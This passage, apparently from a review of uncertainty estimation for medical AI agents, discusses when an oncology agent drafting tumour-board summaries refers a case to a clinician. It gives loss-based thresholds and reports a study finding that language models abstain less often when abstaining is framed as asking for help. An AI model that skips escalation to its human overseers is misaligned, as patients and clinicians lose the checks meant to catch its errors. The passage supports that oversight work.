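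Separate thresholds for each stage would help, but they need more labelled runs, and few runs reach the later stages. As with single answers, recalibration usually improved the probabilities, even with only 25 labelled runs, but did not make them better at identifying the runs that would fail. Labelling a run requires letting the agent finish the task in a test environment, because if the threshold stops the run, nobody can know how it would have ended.

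### When to stop and ask

Referring cases to a clinician is the imaging method that carries over best to language-model agents, because a clinician can answer questions from any kind of model. An imaging model refers a case once, but an agent can ask for help at any step. Lin and colleagues use "intervention advantage", the expected result if the agent asks minus the expected result if it continues. This difference depends on whether a mistake can still be undone.

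Suppose that interrupting a clinician carries a loss of 1 and that the clinician would correct 90% of errors. A wrong summary that reaches the board carries a loss of 100, so the agent should ask before step 5 if 0.9 × 100 × p is more than 1, or when the chance of error p is above about 1%. Opening the wrong report carries a loss of only 2 if the agent can still check it later, so the agent should ask before step 2 only when p is above about 56%. If the chance of error is 10% at both steps, the agent should therefore ask only before step 5.

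None of the scores above could reliably distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk. A hospital should therefore require a clinician to approve every summary before the agent sends it, whatever the score. The clinician can then use the score to decide where to look.

The agent should also try to resolve a doubt before asking about it. In the tumour-board case, it can easily open the 2026 report and find the borderline HER2 score, then search for the result of the further test. If the record contains no result, more searching will not help, and the agent should ask the pathologist. One method in Lin and colleagues' review is to ask the question whose answer should reduce uncertainty the most. "Has the further HER2 test been done, and was it positive?" would be better than "Is this summary correct?", which would make the clinician repeat the agent's work.

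Letting the model choose whether to ask for help is risky. *CLEAR* (2026) tested 17 language models on medical questions with the correct answer missing. On average, the models abstained most often when the option to abstain was worded as a rejection of the other answers, less often when it was worded as an admission of uncertainty, and least often when it was worded as a request for help. In one comparison, the abstention rate fell from 25% for admitting uncertainty to 20% for asking for help. A fixed rule, such as "ask if two biopsy reports disagree and no later test settles it", does not depend on how readily the model asks.

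### Evidence from oncology agents

The review *Precision oncology* identifies only one study, by Ferber and colleagues, that directly supports truly autonomous agents in oncology. The study, *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, gave GPT-4 tools for analysing slides and scans and for searching the medical literature. On 20 realistic patient cases, the agent used the right tools 87.5% of the time and reached correct conclusions 91.0% of the time. These figures do not show whether an uncertainty score could have identified the incorrect conclusions. Oh and colleagues cite the study as a reason to add such a score, so that a clinician is called in when uncertainty has built up, but they did not test this.

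*TumorBoard* (2026) is closest to this section's example. It describes a group of agents that prepares recommendations for patients with brain tumours. The system applies fixed safety rules before giving its final answer, and its output lists what is known, what conflicts, what is missing and what a person needs to decide. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* argues that clinicians need to know which of an agent's outputs to review. The review *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* considers tumour-board support with human review the most realistic near-term use of AI in gynaecological cancer, and warns that agents may fail to recover safely from a wrong intermediate step.

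No oncology study appears to have measured how many of an agent's mistakes such flags caught before they reached a clinician. A test could add known errors, such as an outdated biopsy result, to the records of past cases, then count the errors flagged before the agent sent its summary and the number of unnecessary questions per patient.
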